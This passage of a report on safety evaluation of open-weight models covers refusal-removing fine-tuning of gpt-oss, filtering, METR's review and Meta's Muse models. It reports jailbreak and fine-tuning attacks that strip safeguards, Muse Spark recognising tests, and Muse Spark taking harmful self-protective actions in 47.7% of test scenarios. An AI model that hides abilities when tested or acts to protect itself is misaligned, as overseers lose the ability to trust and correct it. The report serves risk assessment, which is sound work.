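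This is the best published result for a safeguard built into the weights, but the attack was small compared with what a well-funded group could run. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly 0.06% as much text as the original training, which used 550 billion tokens. The same team also built the defence and ran the attacks, an arrangement that has produced inflated claims before. In the team's favour, Casper had helped break other people's defences in the study by Che and colleagues, and the team published the models so that others could attack them.

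The filtered models did well in an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this kind of help adds little danger, because a person who can search for the passage can also read it. That argument is convincing for the single facts in this test, but less so for a model that could gather material from hundreds of papers and work out how it fits together. A 6.9-billion-parameter model would be a poor guide to how well a frontier system might do that.

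The team did not try to match the best models of that size, and trained only until the unfiltered model answered half the questions on the public WMDP-Bio benchmark correctly. The questions test factual knowledge, so they don't cover the planning, troubleshooting and tool use that a real misuse attempt might need. Larger models may also learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and cite gpt-oss, on which OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective. In their reading of the evidence, filtering works best on whole fields of science and has done less well with narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much of the same knowledge.

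A below-threshold result in biology is more likely to hold after the weights are published if the developer successfully filtered the training data than if it relied on unlearning. The test should still include giving the model relevant documents, with and without fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can supply documents and fine-tune it.

### Which effect is largest

None of these studies measured refusals, skill and tools separately on the same model and test, so any ranking of their effects has to combine results from different experiments. The ranking seems to depend mainly on the subject of the test.

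On biology questions, the biggest change usually comes from removing whatever stops the model from answering. Tampering raised the score of the rerouted version of Llama 3 by 40 points and that of the original by one point. A developer that tests a refusal-suppressed model from before any unlearning has therefore already measured most of the effect that short fine-tuning would have on such questions. Filtered models, however, have much less knowledge to uncover, and they gain the most from being given documents to read.

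In cybersecurity, tools and effort seem to matter most. The open models that SaferAI and Irregular tested did not refuse any tasks, so refusals did not lower their scores. Better software produced the large gains described earlier, both for GPT-4 Turbo and for the tiny model that looked for planted flaws. These are probably extreme cases, since a low starting score leaves more room to improve and researchers tend to publish the largest gains. Closed models may also refuse more cyber tasks than these open ones did.

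Comparisons published by companies are harder to use. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that in one test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges and Claude Opus, running in Graphistry's own software, solved 35. Both the model and the software differed, so the seven-challenge gap can't be attributed to either alone. To measure what tools add, a developer has to keep the weights fixed and change only the software.

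Added skill seems to be the smallest effect in these experiments, but it is also the least studied. The attacks on Llama 3 used at most 16 training steps, too few to teach a model much. Longer training by a developer can clearly do more. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often got through the early stages. Its successor completed three of 13 about two months later. An attacker who fine-tunes a published model will usually have far fewer resources than GLM's developer, Z.ai, but far more than an academic team has spent on these tests. The closest measurement of what such an attacker could do is OpenAI's fine-tuning of its own gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues. Casper and colleagues also warn of "capability overhangs", where a little fine-tuning combined with longer reasoning lifts a model well above its advertised performance, and say that these are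 poorly understood for open weights.

A higher score after training doesn't always mean a model has become more skilled. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even on the remaining questions, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology. They suspect that the training helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the points that tampering restored in Llama 3 may likewise reflect test-taking ability rather than knowledge of biology.

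Similar problems affect cyber tests. Help Net Security reports that when Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model kept using memorised code after Irregular told it not to. Testers comparing a model before and after fine-tuning need new or private questions to be sure that a rise of several points means more help for an attacker. If they have only old benchmarks, the cautious course is to subtract the whole rise from the safety margin and then check the transcripts for shortcuts.

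## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of text-only reasoning models that anyone may download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers by training the larger model, which has 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They then ran the company's dangerous capability tests on it. Wallace and colleagues describe the experiment, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's conclusions.

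Earlier developers of open models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates describe only the released version. OpenAI writes in the model card that tests of an open model should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

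OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could push gpt-oss over the High threshold in either area. To assess marginal risk, it also wanted to know how much the release would add to the biological abilities of open models that people could already download.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That restriction makes sense, since a group that could build such a model would gain little from the release.

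However, this attacker differs little from a developer. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to the model card. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is a seven-figure sum like the attacker's budget. The estimate leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries, so the assumed attacker mainly lacks know-how and staff.

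The team used two kinds of training. Anti-refusal training, which rewards compliance, brought refusals close to 0% without making the model worse at general science questions. The team then used domain-specific training to try to raise the model's ability in one dangerous subject. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and specialist data, some of it about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser.

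OpenAI did this with the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models, which most attackers would not have. It did not release the altered models, and Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. They also note that domain-specific training need not be malicious. Training a model to be better at ordinary biology or security work may raise its dangerous abilities as a side effect.

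### Biology results

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for steps that could delay someone trying to make a biological weapon. The table combines expert scores from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts |
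| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a stronger baseline | Below both expert scores |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below experts |

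The score changed most on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored 0 because of refusals. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the expert score, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became better at biology.

After training, the model still fell short of expert level on both tests of working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, even though the team had noticed this weakness early and added training data to address it. This is somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, whose experiments would often go wrong. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on looking at results. An attacker could partly get around this by combining gpt-oss with a model that can process images.

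These comparisons with experts are rough. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study, and its expert baseline comes from 12 people. Wallace and colleagues scored the models on 52 questions, so a score near the baseline would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests, including four automated ones. On those four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well on average as o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model. When both could browse the web, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then one of the strongest open models. The model card is slightly more reassuring, reporting that SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. Both accounts can be right, because the card covers a wider assessment that included long design tasks and manual attempts to misuse the model.

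Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its score on the Tacit Knowledge test. Using more computing when the model answers does not seem to be an easy way to improve its performance in biology, at least for questions of this type.

### Cybersecurity results

OpenAI tested the model's cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a format from hacking competitions, the player has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on high-school and college-level challenges, along with some that weren't sorted by difficulty, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. A cyber range is an imitation computer network in which the model has to plan an attack and carry out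 several linked steps. OpenAI had four easy ranges and one of medium difficulty.

Training made little difference. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model card puts the trained version three percentage points below o3. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges. With hints, Wallace and colleagues report some success, whereas the model card reports none. The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Wallace and colleagues tested a version from shortly before the end of training and the card describes the released model.

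The ranges are a weak basis for comparing gpt-oss with o3 because every model scored zero, so we can't tell which is better or how close either is to succeeding. They are more informative about absolute ability. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five, so a model that solves none without help lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own.

An attacker who fails once can try again. To estimate how much persistence would help, the team fitted a curve to the results on the professional challenges:

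pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts would be fully independent if α were 1, while at 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The team estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

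That number is only a rough guide. OpenAI normally ran each challenge 16 times, and if the curve is based on those runs, the estimate extends far beyond the data. The target is also somewhat arbitrary. The paper uses 75% as an example, while a chart caption refers to a professional level of 50% and also puts the attempts needed in the hundreds.

Whether needing hundreds of attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers could make that many when searching open-source code on their own machines for flaws. Against a live system, so many failures would probably attract attention. The first case matters more for a model with published weights, because no provider can limit the number of attempts.

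The team also tried to raise the cyber scores by training gpt-oss on successful examples from a precursor of o3, having it choose the best of several possible actions at each step, and allowing it more attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

### Why biology scores rose more than cyber scores

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from using the web browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's cyber tests, so there were no refusals for training to remove. The model had a browser but did not try to use it in 74% of runs, and it found something useful for the task by browsing in only 4%.

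Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, not from a lack of security knowledge. It managed time badly, had trouble with its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for long tasks, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking challenges added little.

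This supports the earlier comparison between subjects, in which removing refusals mattered most for biology questions. It also means that other developers can't assume their models would show the same small cyber gain. A model that refuses hacking tasks, or has had little training in long tasks, could improve much more.

The result doesn't show that cyber ability is hard to raise in general. Better software around the model might reduce many of the failures by keeping track of time, handling the tools or returning to an abandoned approach. The small gain shows that one kind of additional training did not fix them.

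### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI's argument depended on o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, and gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall even after adversarial fine-tuning. It followed that gpt-oss was below High too. In the notation used earlier:

M(trained gpt-oss) ≤ M(o3) < T

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release, along with other considerations such as threat models.

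This kind of comparison is convenient because the developer doesn't have to say exactly where the threshold is. It only has to show that a model already judged to be below it, in this case o3, scored higher. But the conclusion is only as reliable as that earlier judgement about o3, and the tests must be relevant to both models.

The argument is fairly strong for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High, so gpt-oss would probably have stayed below High even if the tests had missed a moderate improvement.

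The margin for error is smaller in biology. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. It reports that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. The trained gpt-oss was only slightly below o3, and if OpenAI applied its threshold consistently, the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

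An overall comparison can also hide a strength in one area. In the paper, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three main tests. That one-point difference is well within the noise, but the models' SecureBio averages were also about equal. It is safer to say that gpt-oss was similar to o3 at recalling biological knowledge and worse at troubleshooting.

The classification therefore depends heavily on whether troubleshooting counts. One outside reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test gave a unique signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. Of the four tests METR counted, ProtocolQA was the only one on which o3 was not above the expert baseline. The new TroubleshootingBench supported the same conclusion as ProtocolQA, so OpenAI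 was not relying on one test alone. Keeping troubleshooting in the criteria also seems right, since a model has given only limited help to someone who still can't fix a failed experiment. But "below High" in biology reflected weakness at troubleshooting rather than across the whole subject.

Another problem with using o3 as the reference is that OpenAI offered it as a hosted model, with safeguards that the company can't enforce on downloaded weights. OpenAI applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to its hosted models, whereas Tse and colleagues would set a lower one for open weights. A lower threshold would probably have made no difference in cybersecurity, but even a modest reduction might have changed the outcome in biology.

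### What the tests could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the full extent of gpt-oss's capabilities, possibly because the model lacked some relevant knowledge. Before training the original model, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous documents, especially on biological threats, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The adversarial training did not restore this material, although an attacker might.

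The team had some evidence that restoring the half of the biology data cut from gpt-oss's training would not improve its biology scores much. OpenAI's o4-mini is about as good as gpt-oss on general tests, and OpenAI had not cut its biology data in the same way. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training it had used on gpt-oss, the two models had similar biology scores. This suggests that halving the data had not made gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents, which OpenAI removed with a separate filter. Wallace and colleagues list restoring filtered documents as a possible source of further gains.

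The software around the model was also simple, mainly a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have achieved more with scaffolds that keep a record of progress and divide a task among several copies of a model. This limitation probably matters most in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss often mismanaged its time and tools. OpenAI tried to improve the scaffolding, with little effect, but it tested only one fairly simple idea. The GPT-4 Turbo example showed that a better scaffold can change a cyber score far more than this training did.

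The training data were also limited. The cyber set covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software, which would be among the most valuable targets for an attacker. In biology, the team had some datasets that a novice could not have assembled, so the test simulated a stronger attack than a typical amateur could carry out, but a state or a large company could collect better data.

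These omissions don't show that gpt-oss was above the threshold. The gap in cybersecurity was so wide that several omissions would have to matter at once to close it, but in biology the gap was so small that one might be enough. The most useful extra experiment before release would have been another round of biology training with the filtered documents restored, because it would have tested the largest known difference between OpenAI's attackers and a well-informed outsider.

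### Comparing gpt-oss with other open models

Even if gpt-oss was below the High threshold, it could still have given attackers more help than the open models they already had. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared it with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. After training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but usually by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and indistinguishable from all three on Gryphon Free Response. It was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench.

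OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, which makes the comparison harsher on gpt-oss. An attacker could have improved those models as well, so the measured lead probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The team used prompts to get around the other models' refusals on Gryphon Free Response, so refusals affected their scores less than one might expect.

The team also compared the released gpt-oss, without its browser, with the published versions of the other models. On most biology tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as gpt-oss. This result is harder to interpret because models with equal scores can respond differently to further training. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning as one of the differences their scores don't measure.

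Two of the three rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. SecureBio had already finished its work, so it compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model. OpenAI added the newer models to its own tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could still reach the High threshold, so developers also need to judge absolute risk.

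### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on its method before the release. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from o4-mini, which OpenAI had adversarially fine-tuned first. OpenAI also held a one-hour question session. It then trained gpt-oss for the main experiment in light of their comments, so the reviewers hadn't seen that experiment's results when they made their recommendations.

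Within a deliberately narrow scope, METR could suggest better elicitation or further tests if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess everything the model could do or advise on whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. In response to several of them, OpenAI added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, reported how often the model refused before and after training, and described its assumed attacker more clearly. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran every model. This was a substantial change because the biology classification depended heavily on troubleshooting, which ProtocolQA tests.

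METR considers five of its urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. The sixth was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them.

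Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below experts at troubleshooting, but they can't check how close it came to OpenAI's High threshold. Fixing the thresholds before seeing the scores would be a good protection against adjusting them to fit, but outsiders have to trust that OpenAI did so. METR suggests sharing thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them, which would solve this problem without requiring OpenAI to keep the same tests forever.

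It is also unclear how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. According to METR, the model card reports 9, but the card gives no separate total for METR. It lists 22 recommendations from all reviewers, with 11 acted on, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. METR's own table shows that OpenAI implemented 5 of 7 recommendations on elicitation, 2 of 6 on additional tests, 0 of 1 on mitigations and 1 of 3 on other information, for a total of 8. Counting the one recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed would give 9, which may explain the difference, though METR doesn't say so.

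By any of these counts, OpenAI acted on about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones. It did least on additional tests, carrying out only two of the six that METR suggested. OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations from the reviewers as a group. Besides keeping ProtocolQA, it declined to apply best-of-several scaffolding to every test because it expected little further gain. It also declined to compare open and closed models with refusals scored as zero, because its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in most tests.

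METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from a passage about the High criteria, because OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but the missing detail concerned the issue on which it was least satisfied.

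METR also points out a risk that OpenAI did not ask it to consider. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the improved model. Someone without the money or skill to make that model could then misuse it.

The assumed budget of millions of dollars covers many criminals and small groups but not every company with an ordinary reason to improve a biology model, which is a significant gap. OpenAI's tests therefore support only a limited conclusion, that an attacker of the assumed kind would probably not have reached High with the methods of mid-2025.

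### What has changed since the release

Wallace and colleagues report the same measurements in the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but they state the conclusion differently. The August 2025 version said the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The ICLR abstract ends by saying they believe the net new harm from releasing it "is limited", but they did not run a new test of that conclusion. OpenAI's online model card still gives the original findings.

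Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports that OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a safety policy supplied by the user. Success at this task neither confirms nor undermines the earlier finding, because the training had a different purpose. The release does illustrate how easily a published model can be used to make new ones.

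Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in that category, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). This doesn't raise gpt-oss's score, but developers can no longer assume that the best models are far below the High threshold and that newer open models must be even further below it.

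The original result also doesn't cover scaffolds or helper models that did not exist in 2025. Since the weights are public, another well-funded group could repeat the training with current methods. A low score would strengthen the 2025 finding, especially if the group restored the missing biology data and used a stronger scaffold.

Wallace and colleagues did not expect the result to hold for future models. If progress continued at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open models might reach High. Developers would then need new ways to stop users from training them for dangerous tasks, and society would need better protection against biological and cyber threats.

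## Meta's Muse models, first closed and then open

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold even with fine-tuning. Meta, by contrast, judged in April 2026 that Muse Spark, the first Muse model, was dangerously capable in chemistry and biology, and offered it only as a hosted product with safeguards. Meta then opened an API and published a much smaller model, and in October it published the weights of a successor to Muse Spark.

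| Model | Release in 2026 | Access | Meta's risk finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Meta AI, the company's assistant | High in chemistry and biology without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Meta AI and an API | High in chemistry and biology and possibly in cybersecurity without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open weights, 30 billion parameters | Chemistry and biology tested, other areas inferred from Muse Spark |
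| Muse Spark Open | October | Open weights, 816 billion parameters | Met Meta's thresholds for release |

### Muse Spark in April

Meta rates a model "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to catastrophe. One such scenario is a small group with low or moderate skill succeeding at complex chemical or biological work. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the model did well enough on its tests that Meta could not rule this out.

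Some of the tests measured general scientific skill. Muse Spark scored 87.3 on ProtocolQA, the laboratory troubleshooting test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 77.5. The two companies may have run ProtocolQA in different forms, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI had placed gpt-oss below its biology threshold largely because that model was weak at troubleshooting. Meta could not have made the same argument for Muse Spark, which it describes as substantially better than human experts at biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

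Other tests covered the practical steps an attacker would have to complete, including acquiring, producing and delivering a harmful agent. On these tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it identifies only by letter in its summary.

| Test area | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
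| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did about as well as Muse Spark except on chemical threats. So anyone could already download a model with much of the ability that worried Meta, which supports the view that publishing Muse Spark would have added little risk. The argument is weaker for chemistry, and three tests can't show that two models would be equally useful to an attacker.

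Meta's assessment of biological risk concentrated on whether Muse Spark could help less skilled people make weapons of low or medium impact, or help skilled groups match known high-impact agents. Meta thought the model might pose similar risks in the development of new biological weapons. It postponed a full assessment of those risks until a future deployment called for one, because it was offering Muse Spark only through its own product, without an API.

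To reduce the risk, Meta made its assistant refuse dangerous requests, tried to detect and deter people who kept making them, and monitored users' activity over long periods. The deployed assistant refused 98.0% of requests on one biological benchmark and 99.4% on a chemical one, compared with 75.4% and 88.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta rated the risk remaining after these safeguards "moderate or lower".

That rating applies only where Meta can enforce the safeguards. In its launch post, Meta attributed Muse Spark's refusals to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the system. Of these, only filtering is hard to undo once people have the weights. Even after filtering, the model scored 88.4 on WMDP-Bio, almost the same as GPT-5.4, and had far more knowledge than the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues trained. Filtering alone would therefore not have made it safe to publish.

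Some attacks succeeded even in the hosted product. Automated attackers that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers also found a handful of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Meta fixed most of these in its assistant before launch. If Meta had published the weights, it could only have offered users a corrected copy.

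For cybersecurity, by contrast, Meta based its "moderate or lower" risk rating mainly on the model's lack of ability. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, compared with a reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. Irregular, the security firm that built CyScenarioBench, also tested the model on simpler, separate tasks, and describes its basic cyber knowledge as solid in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. OpenAI found a similar pattern with gpt-oss, which also did much better on individual challenges than on linked attacks.

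Another outside group, Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Test results could be misleading if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Meta followed up and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. It could not rule out more sophisticated strategic behaviour from these tests alone. In chemistry and biology, however, Meta had already rated the model high risk, and hidden ability would only reinforce that decision because the model would be even more capable than its scores suggest.

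Meta ran some tests on a refusal-suppressed version but did no adversarial fine-tuning, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". This was reasonable for a chat product, and Meta promised additional reports if it later released the model in substantially different ways. Fine-tuning could hardly have changed the rating in chemistry and biology, but it might have changed the one in cybersecurity, so the April cyber result was incomplete as evidence for open release.

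### Muse Spark 1.1 and the API

In July Meta updated the model and let outside developers build on it through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) focuses on the API because developers can write their own instructions, connect tools and build their own software around the model. Meta treats the risk from API access as an upper bound on the added risk from its other products, including Meta AI.

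This is a sensible use of the containment argument, as long as Meta AI has no tools that outside developers can't connect or reproduce.

The new tests changed the cybersecurity rating. With its safeguards off, Meta could no longer rule out that the model was high risk.

| Cybersecurity test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Meta's selection of capture-the-flag challenges | 72.0% | 89.9% |
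| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The April rating lasted about ten weeks. Because Meta changed both the model and the form of access, we can't tell from these scores what effect wider access alone would have had. They do show that a below-threshold result can stop being valid when a developer updates the model, even if users see it as the same product. If Meta had reused the April cyber result for the API, it would have missed a change in its own assessment.

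Meta also interpreted the scores fairly cautiously. The model still failed almost every multi-stage scenario, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26.0% of runs. Meta accepted that it could not rule out high risk and added safeguards, although it could have emphasised those failures to argue that the model was below the threshold.

In chemistry and biology, Meta kept the high-risk rating from April. It repeated the tests of scientific skill and found modest changes in both directions, with the score on tasks about human pathogens rising from 55.7 to 61.9 and the score on molecular biology tasks falling by about a point. For the tests of practical steps towards an attack, Meta refers readers to the results for the original model. Reusing those results was safe because they already indicated danger, so Meta was going to apply the stronger protections even though the updated model might be somewhat better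 or worse than its predecessor.

Meta gave the April model an average score of 46.2 on a set of biological design tasks in its first report, but 39.2 in its second. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.2, an improvement of either 9 or 16 points depending on which April score is used. A developer that wants to add such a gain to a safety margin needs to run both models under the same conditions.

Meta did not always repeat every test for a new form of access. In Contemplating mode, several copies of the model work in parallel and reason for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the subset of the original tests most relevant to this mode and its abilities. That is a practical compromise if the developer can explain why the results of the tests it didn't repeat should still hold. More reasoning and more copies can raise scores without any change to the weights,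 so results from the ordinary mode don't automatically apply to Contemplating.

Meta also had to recheck that its chemical and biological protections worked, and it adapted them to the API and added new ones. On a general jailbreak benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 25.2% for the original model to 0.5%. This improvement in resistance to prompts would be weak evidence about open weights, because Che and colleagues found that a method that resisted prompts almost completely could fail after a few steps of fine-tuning.

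### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes it as derived from Muse Spark, under a licence that allows nearly any use. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that it uses less computing power than other models but can still run AI agents.

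Meta tested Glimmer's chemical and biological ability directly, but inferred its cyber and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark's. Loss of control covers the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes or undermines the tests and monitoring meant to catch this. Meta had to test Glimmer directly in chemistry and biology because Muse Spark was high risk in those areas, so its results could not provide reassurance about Glimmer.

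In cybersecurity, the inference relies on smaller models usually being weaker. If Muse Spark is below the threshold and Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark, Glimmer is below it too. This works while both models are hosted in the same way. It can fail when Glimmer's weights are public and Meta has tested Muse Spark only as a hosted model, because people can then train Glimmer and build software around it in ways Meta never tried on either model.

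Let m be the margin by which Muse Spark stayed below the threshold, d the amount by which Glimmer is weaker, and g the most that open access can add to Glimmer's score. The inference holds if:

g < m + d

In a hypothetical case, the threshold is 45 solved tasks, Muse Spark solves 30 and Glimmer solves 20. Then m is 15 and d is 10, so Glimmer stays below the threshold as long as open access adds fewer than 25 tasks. It would stay well below if open access raised its score by only a few points, as OpenAI's cyber training did for gpt-oss. It would reach the threshold if someone found a scaffold that helped it as much as the later scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo.

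Meta raised Muse Spark's Cybench score by 27.5 points in about ten weeks with version 1.1. Few attackers could match Meta's resources, and the update may have involved more than extra training, but the original April version still had plenty of room to improve in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues could argue that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss so heavily that outsiders would gain little. That argument would have been wrong for the original Muse Spark, and a developer would need separate evidence to make it for Glimmer.

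The inference also depends on which version of Muse Spark is the reference. The April version was below the threshold mainly because it lacked ability, and this kind of result can support a conclusion about a weaker model. Version 1.1 was rated "moderate or lower" only with Meta's safeguards in place. A downloaded copy of Glimmer has no such safeguards, so that rating can't be applied to it.

A loss-of-control rating is harder to infer because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Meta considered Muse Spark unable to carry out the long, creative research needed to speed up AI development beyond its ability to test it. A smaller model probably can't do that either, but a weaker model can be more inclined to misbehave than a stronger one. In a test that puts a model in situations where it might take harmful actions to protect itself or its goals, the original Muse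 Spark did so 47.7% of the time, and Meta reports 1.1% for the next version. Such a large difference between two closely related models makes it unsafe to assume that Glimmer behaves like either of them.

Adversarially fine-tuning Glimmer itself would be the most direct check on the cyber inference. It would take much less compute than fine-tuning a model with several hundred billion parameters, and the testers could add a good scaffold in the same run. For loss of control, a developer can simply rerun the behavioural tests on the smaller model.

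### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to open the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The promised model came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that it builds on version 1.2, with additional safety training to prepare it for use outside Meta's controls.

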